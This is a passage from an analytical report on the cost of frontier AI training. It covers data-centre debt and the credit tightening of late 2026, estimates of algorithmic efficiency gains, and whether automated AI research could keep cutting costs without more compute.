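If lenders refused to cover the gap, construction would slow rather than stop. The four companies' operations generated roughly $185 billion in cash in the quarter, enough at that rate to pay for about $740 billion of capital expenditure a year. Without borrowing, spending could grow about as fast as cash flow, at 23% a year instead of 70%.

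The companies also have future lease commitments that do not yet appear on their balance sheets. According to the investment firm PIMCO, these rose from $675 billion in February 2026 to $822 billion in later filings. Developers rent from cloud companies, which rent from data-centre owners, which borrow from investors. If a developer's revenue fell short, the cloud companies, data-centre owners and investors could all lose money.

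### The fall in AI shares and the cost of borrowing

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. Alphabet lost more than 12% on October 29, its largest one-day fall since going public. The Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies fell 6.4% on November 5, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Many winning candidates had promised limits on data centres. *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes November 5 as the worst day for technology shares since the pandemic.

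Credit had started to tighten earlier. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in August, banks led by Morgan Stanley were planning to resell $15 billion of debt for a Texas data centre that Anthropic would rent with Google's backing. By early October, all four high-yield data-centre bonds since July had sold below face value, compared with three of the previous ten, according to *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董). Several large banks had become choosier, although no major deal had been withdrawn.

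After November 5, some lenders became reluctant to finance new deals even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic, according to banking sources in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Guarantees of this kind made Anthropic's $50 billion plan possible. The same article quotes finance lawyer Chris Poggi as saying that debt investors' books "have become full". A guarantee makes a loan safer, but it doesn't help a bank that already has as much AI debt as it wants.

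Borrowing costs rose unevenly. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds. It measured spreads, the extra interest that investors demand above a safe benchmark, and found these median increases over the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Increase in spread, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
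| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |

The three months include September and October, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from the fall in shares. The increase and the fall had some of the same causes, including doubts about whether AI investment would pay off quickly enough. The large amount of new debt also contributed. In roughly a week before the election, the five largest cloud companies sold $67 billion of bonds, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. New AI bonds sold in November yielded an average of about 0.18 percentage points more than comparable existing bonds, compared with less than 0.07 points more for other borrowers' new bonds.

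The higher rates have only a small effect on training costs. Adding 1.18 points to the 6% rate in the chip lease above would raise Anthropic's yearly payment from $8.2 billion to about $8.5 billion, or 3%. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 was far larger. Higher rates affect data-centre developers more, because a developer's profit is the difference between the return on a project and the cost of its debt. If a project returns 12% and borrowing costs nearly as much, the developer has little reason to build it.

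There is less evidence that building plans have changed. In late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion only because of the late deliveries. According to 杨, in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*, Meta was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and its spending commitments had grown from about $700 billion in July to $825 billion. But these plans predate November 5, so they cannot show how the companies responded to it.

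Companies with weaker credit have already changed how they borrow. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, dropped a planned bond in October and obtained a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup the same month. Morgan Stanley's strategists expect the four largest cloud companies to keep to their plans, while those with lower credit ratings may have to spend less, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). State and local bans could delay construction even where money is available. Goldman Sachs estimates that they could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity.

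### Is finance already the limit?

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case study is good evidence that investors would lend very large sums to a young company, but it covers only one developer, which was growing exceptionally fast. It also includes only deals that succeeded, so it leaves out any projects that failed to find lenders.

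Anthropic's share sale in November supports the conclusion. Two weeks after the worst of the fall, it sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had proposed. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls the sale the biggest initial offering by money raised at the outset. Anthropic sold 956 million of the shares itself, which brought in about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The fall probably did reduce the money raised and the valuation. In October, Tully had reported expectations that the sale would raise about $100 billion and value the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The final valuation was roughly $1.5 trillion.

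With the $131 billion it already held, Anthropic would have about $210 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it could buy around 5.5 gigawatts of data centres without borrowing, which would cover its hardware needs for a while. But $210 billion is less than half of the $441 billion it has already promised to pay.

Developers without that much cash, or without a supplier willing to guarantee their rent, depend on the lenders who were pulling back in November. Finance could already be the limit for them, even though it has hardly changed the hourly price of compute.

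## How better algorithms lower the cost of a given ability

Better methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability, but they have not made the best models cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training that cost $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) puts the fall in cost at 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the largest known training run as of 2025, for Grok 4, cost about $490 million, more than 11,000 times as much as GPT-2's.

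The price of running models shows the same split. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on those benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

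### How researchers measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to train models with the old and new methods side by side, but this is expensive at frontier scale. Most researchers instead compare published models from different years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

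loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then treated newer models as if they had more parameters and training data than they really did, by factors that grew each year. The growth rates that best fitted the models' scores implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (1.8 to 6.3). Extended over about nine years, this trend gives a 22,000-fold gain, but no two models in the data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold.

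*The Price of Progress* finds a similar gain, about 3-fold a year, in the compute needed to use a model. The study starts with the price of running a benchmark, which also falls because chips get cheaper and providers compete. To remove the effect of competition, it looks only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so providers cannot charge much more than their costs. It then divides the remaining price decline by the fall in hardware prices. The result is only weak evidence about the compute needed to train a model.

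Studies that measure training efficiency with benchmark scores mostly give higher figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists three from 2025, whose central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold gains a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and compiled the list, now guesses that efficiency rises about 10-fold a year including later training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

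Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models with methods and data from different years and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) extrapolated from small experiments to the scale of 2023 and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
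|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer | About 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Data and model design at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model, 2024–2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, benchmark studies | Mostly pretraining | 3–20 |
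| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers get many of the highest estimates by choosing a benchmark score and looking for later models that reached it with less and less compute. The result depends heavily on the starting model. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, in a year. But OpenAI probably had better methods than xAI all along, so the comparison mixes differences between companies with progress over time. In a study listed by Epoch AI, Aaron Scher found a median reduction of 16-fold a year for this kind of comparison.

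A related weakness of the 2024 study is that it assumes all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill suggests in a critique that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Estimates based on loss also leave out reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement came without any reduction in loss. Some of that improvement came from reasoning models doing more computation each time someone uses them.

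For pretraining, the evidence best fits a two- to threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. The compute needed to match a particular older model can fall much faster, especially if that model used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability.

### Where the gains come from

Better data may have contributed more than better algorithms. Patel and Han combined seven model designs with seven public data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data set contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data set drew on the whole web, filtered by a program that had learned which pages improve a model. Millidge (2025) had already argued in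 *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the gains, though he saw signs that new architectures and training algorithms were starting to matter more.

The two savings together come to less than their product. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but a gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only 15-fold over six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a similar shortfall when it combined several improvements to model design, which together saved 7.9-fold instead of the 21.7-fold that their separate gains implied. Forecasts that multiply individual improvements will therefore tend to be too high.

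Frontier models may also benefit less from careful filtering. Patel and Han point out that a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text without losing the useful parts, and that a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the same text many times. They believe better model design was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models cannot show.

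The biggest change in architecture was the switch in 2017 and 2018 from LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, to the Transformer. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each token, which cuts the compute needed by roughly another factor of two. The most important change in training recipes came in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Most other changes to the recipe each cut compute by less than a factor of two.

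Lower numerical precision reduces the dollar cost of each operation but not the number of operations, so the saving does not appear in FLOP counts. Byrnes stresses that such savings are limited. Going from 16-bit to 1-bit numbers takes four halvings, so if each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be 16-fold. The savings from higher utilisation are also limited. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining, so perfect use of the chips would cut the cost by a factor of about three to seven.

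In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. However, researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. If they also counted the larger model's, the saving on the first distilled model would disappear, although later ones would still take little compute to train.

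### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested whether the Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. Its experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for notable models of 2023, gives

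352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

where 352 is the gain from the Transformer, 3.7 the gain from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 the gain from everything else. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction both save more as compute grows, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain may be only 20-fold.

Efficiency can therefore seem to improve when nobody has improved the method. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM by about 2.2, so if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by about 63% a year. A mixture-of-experts model stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer from year to year, so its efficiency does not grow when measured against that baseline.

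If a developer could no longer increase its budget, its compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, by 49% a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 15% a year instead of 63%. Holding spending constant would therefore slow some of the efficiency gains as well as the growth in compute.

The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stop several orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, and they leave out post-training and improvements in data. Epoch AI quotes an earlier calculation from the same project that went up to 10²³ FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that AI companies compare new methods with ones that are only a few months old. Compute grows little in that time, so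 scale would inflate the companies' own figures only slightly.

Byrnes uses the same experiments to argue that the usual figures exaggerate progress in algorithms. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, but Byrnes thinks this figure partly counts the same gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who bring it back to 60% make the chips 1.5 times as productive. An outsider who has already counted the extra chips should not add this as a separate gain.

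Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, calls his account a quick one and invites corrections. It is also narrower than it may seem, because his 30% excludes better data, distillation and reinforcement learning. For nanochat, he suggests this rough breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (data) = 600.

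If that is about right, cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the saving, but so do learning algorithms.

### What a saving buys

If a new method makes every training run F times cheaper, a developer can afford to continue on the same path of ability for longer. In the time-to-ceiling formula, the starting cost C becomes C/F, and the time becomes

ln(B × F/C) ÷ ln(g) = ln(B/C) ÷ ln(g) + ln(F) ÷ ln(g).

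The last term is the delay. It does not depend on the size of the budget or on today's cost.

| One-off saving | Delay if costs grow 2.4-fold a year | Delay if costs grow 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 7.9 years | 5.5 years |

Algorithmic efficiency has to improve faster than it has in the past to slow the growth in costs, because the measured growth in costs already reflects past gains. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and training compute 5-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold and costs, at the current rise in price-performance, grow 3.4-fold. If efficiency instead rose 6-fold a year and developers still wanted only 15-fold growth in effective compute, costs would grow 1.7-fold. A $400 million run would then take 13 years to reach 1% of US output, instead of 5.5.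 Efficiency would have to rise 10-fold a year to keep costs flat.

Developers have rarely used better algorithms only to match existing models at lower cost. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recent example. The company matched the pretraining loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used ten times as much compute, at a cost of about $4 million, to train a model that beat every openly available base model. Magic estimates that such a model would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. Even so, Magic spent eight times what it needed to match DeepSeek, and it plans to keep scaling.

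OpenAI's recent progress may also come from both better methods and more compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The loss record alone does not show how much of this faster decline came from efficiency and how much from compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI solved problems that had held back its pretraining for two years, then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and a lot of unused compute. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up, and the 2026 rate should not be read as a new trend in efficiency.

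### Whether cheap followers reduce the reward

A frontier developer has to earn back its costs before others can offer the same ability cheaply. If the price fell 5-fold a year and customers kept buying the same amount, all future revenue from that ability would equal about seven months of revenue at the starting price (1 ÷ ln(5) = 0.62 years). With a 10-fold yearly fall, it would equal about five months. Customers actually buy more as prices fall, and the developer's own costs fall too, but most of the profit from being first probably still comes early.

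Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of spending more will eventually shrink. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Their scaling law is

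loss = 1,070 × (effective compute)^(−0.155) + 1.7.

At first, the larger budget widens the gap in loss. The gap later shrinks because the big spender has little avoidable loss left, while better chips and methods continue to lower the small spender's loss. With these numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the big spender is by then paying about $336 million for a run, and to 0.01 after twenty.

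The model probably overstates how much better algorithms help small developers. If many gains appear only at large scale, a $1,000 run benefits less from them than a frontier run does. Using Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year for the small developer's algorithmic progress, and leaving everything else unchanged, the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.24, nearly three times what the model predicts. Even a small gap in loss can matter a lot commercially, since customers may pay much more for an AI system that makes slightly fewer mistakes in a long task. The paper acknowledges that its argument may not hold for reinforcement learning, synthetic data or direct competition between AI systems, where a slight advantage can decide who wins.

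The paper's own data on real models are mixed. Cheap-to-run models came closer to the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when the paper used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap between small and leading models stayed the same or grew.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that open-weight models are improving quickly but not catching up. Ivanov's figure for the best open-weight models is a gain of 13.3 points a year, compared with 16.6 for the best models overall. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take about three months longer each year to match a frontier model. This is a rough estimate because the two rates may cover different periods. Open-weight models can still take much of the lower-priced business. *The Price of Progress* reports that in November 2025 they were most of the best-value models at low and medium prices on a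 difficult science test, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

So far, customers have paid Anthropic several times what it costs to serve them, even though cheaper alternatives exist. Magic's result suggests that a company with better methods could need far less money than the competitor it is trying to catch. However, Magic compared its models only with open ones, and its $4 million figure excludes the cost of research and later training.

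Followers that rely on distillation also need a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but doesn't give access to more advanced ones. If rapid copying led frontier developers to cut their spending, followers would soon have nothing new to copy.

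## Whether automated research could keep cutting costs without more compute

For AI to keep progressing at its current pace without training costs rising, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about tenfold a year instead of roughly threefold. AI itself might make this possible. Better models can do more research and find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable on the same chips. If this feedback loop were strong enough, efficiency gains would accelerate even if developers bought no more chips. The main doubt is that experiments need compute, no matter how many researchers there are to design them.

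### Where the loop can weaken

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a three-stage loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger than before, after reading *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A moderate gain in ability had brought a large gain in labour. The potential supply of AI labour is also very large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if a copy needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, even ten million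 copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

AI may also remain unable to do some tasks. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research labour could speed up at most tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two effects of better technology: cheaper AI labour and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. Cheaper labour alone does little to speed up the tasks that still need people.

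At the second stage, there may be too little compute for the available labour to run experiments. At the third, ideas may get harder to find. Davidson sees only slightly stronger evidence than before that these two stages work despite these limits, and thinks the question "could go either way". Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without a self-sustaining acceleration.

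### How labour and compute combine

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for the second stage in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where every quantity is 1 today. If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays fixed, progress is 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadruples, it is 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. Doubling the speed by labour alone would take about 3.5 times the labour.

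Here, an increase in labour means that employees do everything faster. Quadrupling the number of employees would help much less than quadrupling their speed, partly because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Running more copies of an AI researcher is like hiring more people, so a hundred times as many copies would count as less than a hundred times the labour.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would change the 2.1 to 1.5 or 2.6. Anthropic seems to have assumed an even lower exponent, about 0.25. It reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. On that split,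 algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. That would take a fortyfold gain in labour if the exponent were about 0.25, but only a 5.3-fold gain with Greenblatt's 0.55. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic may have meant something different by productivity, so some of this disagreement could be about definitions.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, although it takes more and more labour to do so. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Greenblatt's formula is the special case σ = 1 of a more general one:

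research effort = (0.45 × compute^ρ + 0.55 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. With compute fixed at 1, effort is then 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ labour). The labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so effort can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times today's level. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, but the ceiling can be high:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 4 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
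|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 13 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.5 | 41 | No limit |

With four times the labour, the estimated speed-up is fairly similar for every elasticity from 0.5 upwards. The estimates diverge widely only as labour grows further, so early evidence is hard to interpret. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. It does not rule out an elasticity of 0.5, under which research would now be close to the fastest pace possible without more compute.

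Anthropic's compute also grew during that speed-up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) documents how quickly the company has been adding it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more research compute. After accounting for that compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. No frontier company has yet tested what automated research can do with a fixed supply of chips.

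### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

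The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. The second estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other.

The estimates differ because they measure compute in different units. The baseline uses operations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace labor. The second estimate uses experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, so they presumably cannot do without these experiments.

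Neither version is clearly right. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. The second version has a worse data problem because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments each company could run, which the method needs to observe. The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI's estimates for the same year suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

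The baseline estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling. In Cottier and colleagues' cost breakdown of four models, staff made up about the same share of development costs for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which would fit an elasticity near 1. The evidence is too thin to show whether the bottleneck would be severe, almost absent, or somewhere in between.

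### When progress would accelerate by itself

Even with plenty of compute, researchers find the easier improvements first. Whether automated research can keep cutting costs therefore depends on whether the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists summarise this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

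Forethought gives the example of one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then speeds up, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. At r = 1, the pace stays constant because each doubling takes twice as much work as the last but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

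Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r in five areas of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. The last column of this table multiplies their estimates by Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, for reasons explained below.

| Area | Central estimate of r | 90% range | r × 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 0.45 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.59 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.79 |
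| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.87 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.95 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish, and its central estimate is below 1. Its range here comes from the published standard error. For each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They warn that a different count could change the results, and that they had too little data to check whether the model was right. Researchers may also favor fields where progress already looks easy. A cruder method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, gives 2.4 for chess, almost three times Erdil and colleagues' central estimate.

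For language models, even the rate of efficiency improvement is disputed. If research effort grows 1.8-fold a year, as OpenAI's research compute did in 2025, the cruder method gives an r of 1.9 for a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, but 0.8 for Patel and Han's estimate of a 1.57-fold gain. Whether r falls above or below the dividing line therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is used.

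Forethought started from the computer vision result and an estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, which it got by dividing a 28% yearly improvement by 7% growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. It adjusted upwards for gains that efficiency measures miss, such as better post-training and new abilities, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. Because all the evidence comes from a period when compute was growing, it lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. The default in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, is 1.25.

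Greenblatt's formula gives a similar reduction. Past estimates of r come from a period when labour and compute both grew. If only labour grows, doubling it multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Acceleration then requires r × 0.55 to exceed 1, so r must be above about 1.8. Of the five areas in the table, only SAT solvers have an estimated r that high. Multiplying Forethought's range of 1 to 4 by 0.55 gives 0.55 to 2.2, almost exactly the range Forethought chose by judgement.

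This threshold may be too strict, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Greenblatt distinguishes two kinds of experiment in an *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and research labour. Some run or briefly train an existing model, and the compute they need falls as fast as the compute needed to run AI researchers. For others, which train a model from scratch, it falls more slowly, so researchers on fixed hardware would have to keep shrinking these experiments relative to the frontier. If most useful experiments are of the first kind, the threshold for r moves back towards 1. If progress depends on training frontier-sized models from scratch, the Whitfill and Wu estimate near zero is more relevant, since better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier model grow together.

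### Whether small experiments are enough

Because methods such as the Transformer save more compute in larger runs, past efficiency gains may have depended on growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that pretraining efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 3.5-fold a year. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which can happen only once.

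Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale, because a model too weak to succeed at a task has no successful attempts to learn from. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, but even DeepSeek relied on methods that work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If each increase in compute makes a new set of methods practical, researchers with fixed hardware will eventually use up the methods available to them.

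Without more compute, automated researchers could still learn much more from each small experiment. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could check every experiment for bugs before it started, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare its result with all earlier ones. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and improving the software around a model.

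Past advances support both sides. A careful researcher could have seen in tiny experiments that the Transformer had an advantage and that this advantage grew with scale. The Chinchilla correction, however, made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but cut the compute needed at frontier scale by a factor of ten or more. Small runs would have given researchers little reason to look for it, although someone who carefully fitted scaling laws to those runs might have found it.

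But even if AI researchers discover a better training method, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute cannot benefit from it if the savings appear only in larger runs. The argument about small experiments addresses the concern that research would run out of evidence, but it addresses less fully the concern that the best remaining ideas cut costs only in larger runs.

Scale dependence may also be a reason for optimism. Future training runs may be large enough to make many untried methods practical. If developers stopped adding chips at that point, automated researchers might still have a great deal to find, though past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how much.

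### What this means for the cost of training

By Greenblatt's formula, a one-time quadrupling of research labour makes algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast, which would turn a threefold yearly gain in efficiency into a tenfold one (3^2.1 ≈ 10). That is just enough to keep training costs flat at the current pace of progress. The speedup would not last, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the model behind r, a lasting 2.1-fold rise in effort eventually makes efficiency 2.1^r times what it would otherwise have been. If r is 1.44, the value for computer vision, training to a given ability ends up costing about a third as much. If costs grow 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, that saving delays the date when they reach any given budget by about a year.

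If labour and compute are poor substitutes, even unlimited labour would save little more. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort stops rising at 2.2 times today's level, and the eventual saving is again about threefold. Some forecasts tie progress to compute even more closely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. If so, a developer could not count on better algorithms to replace the chips it had stopped buying.

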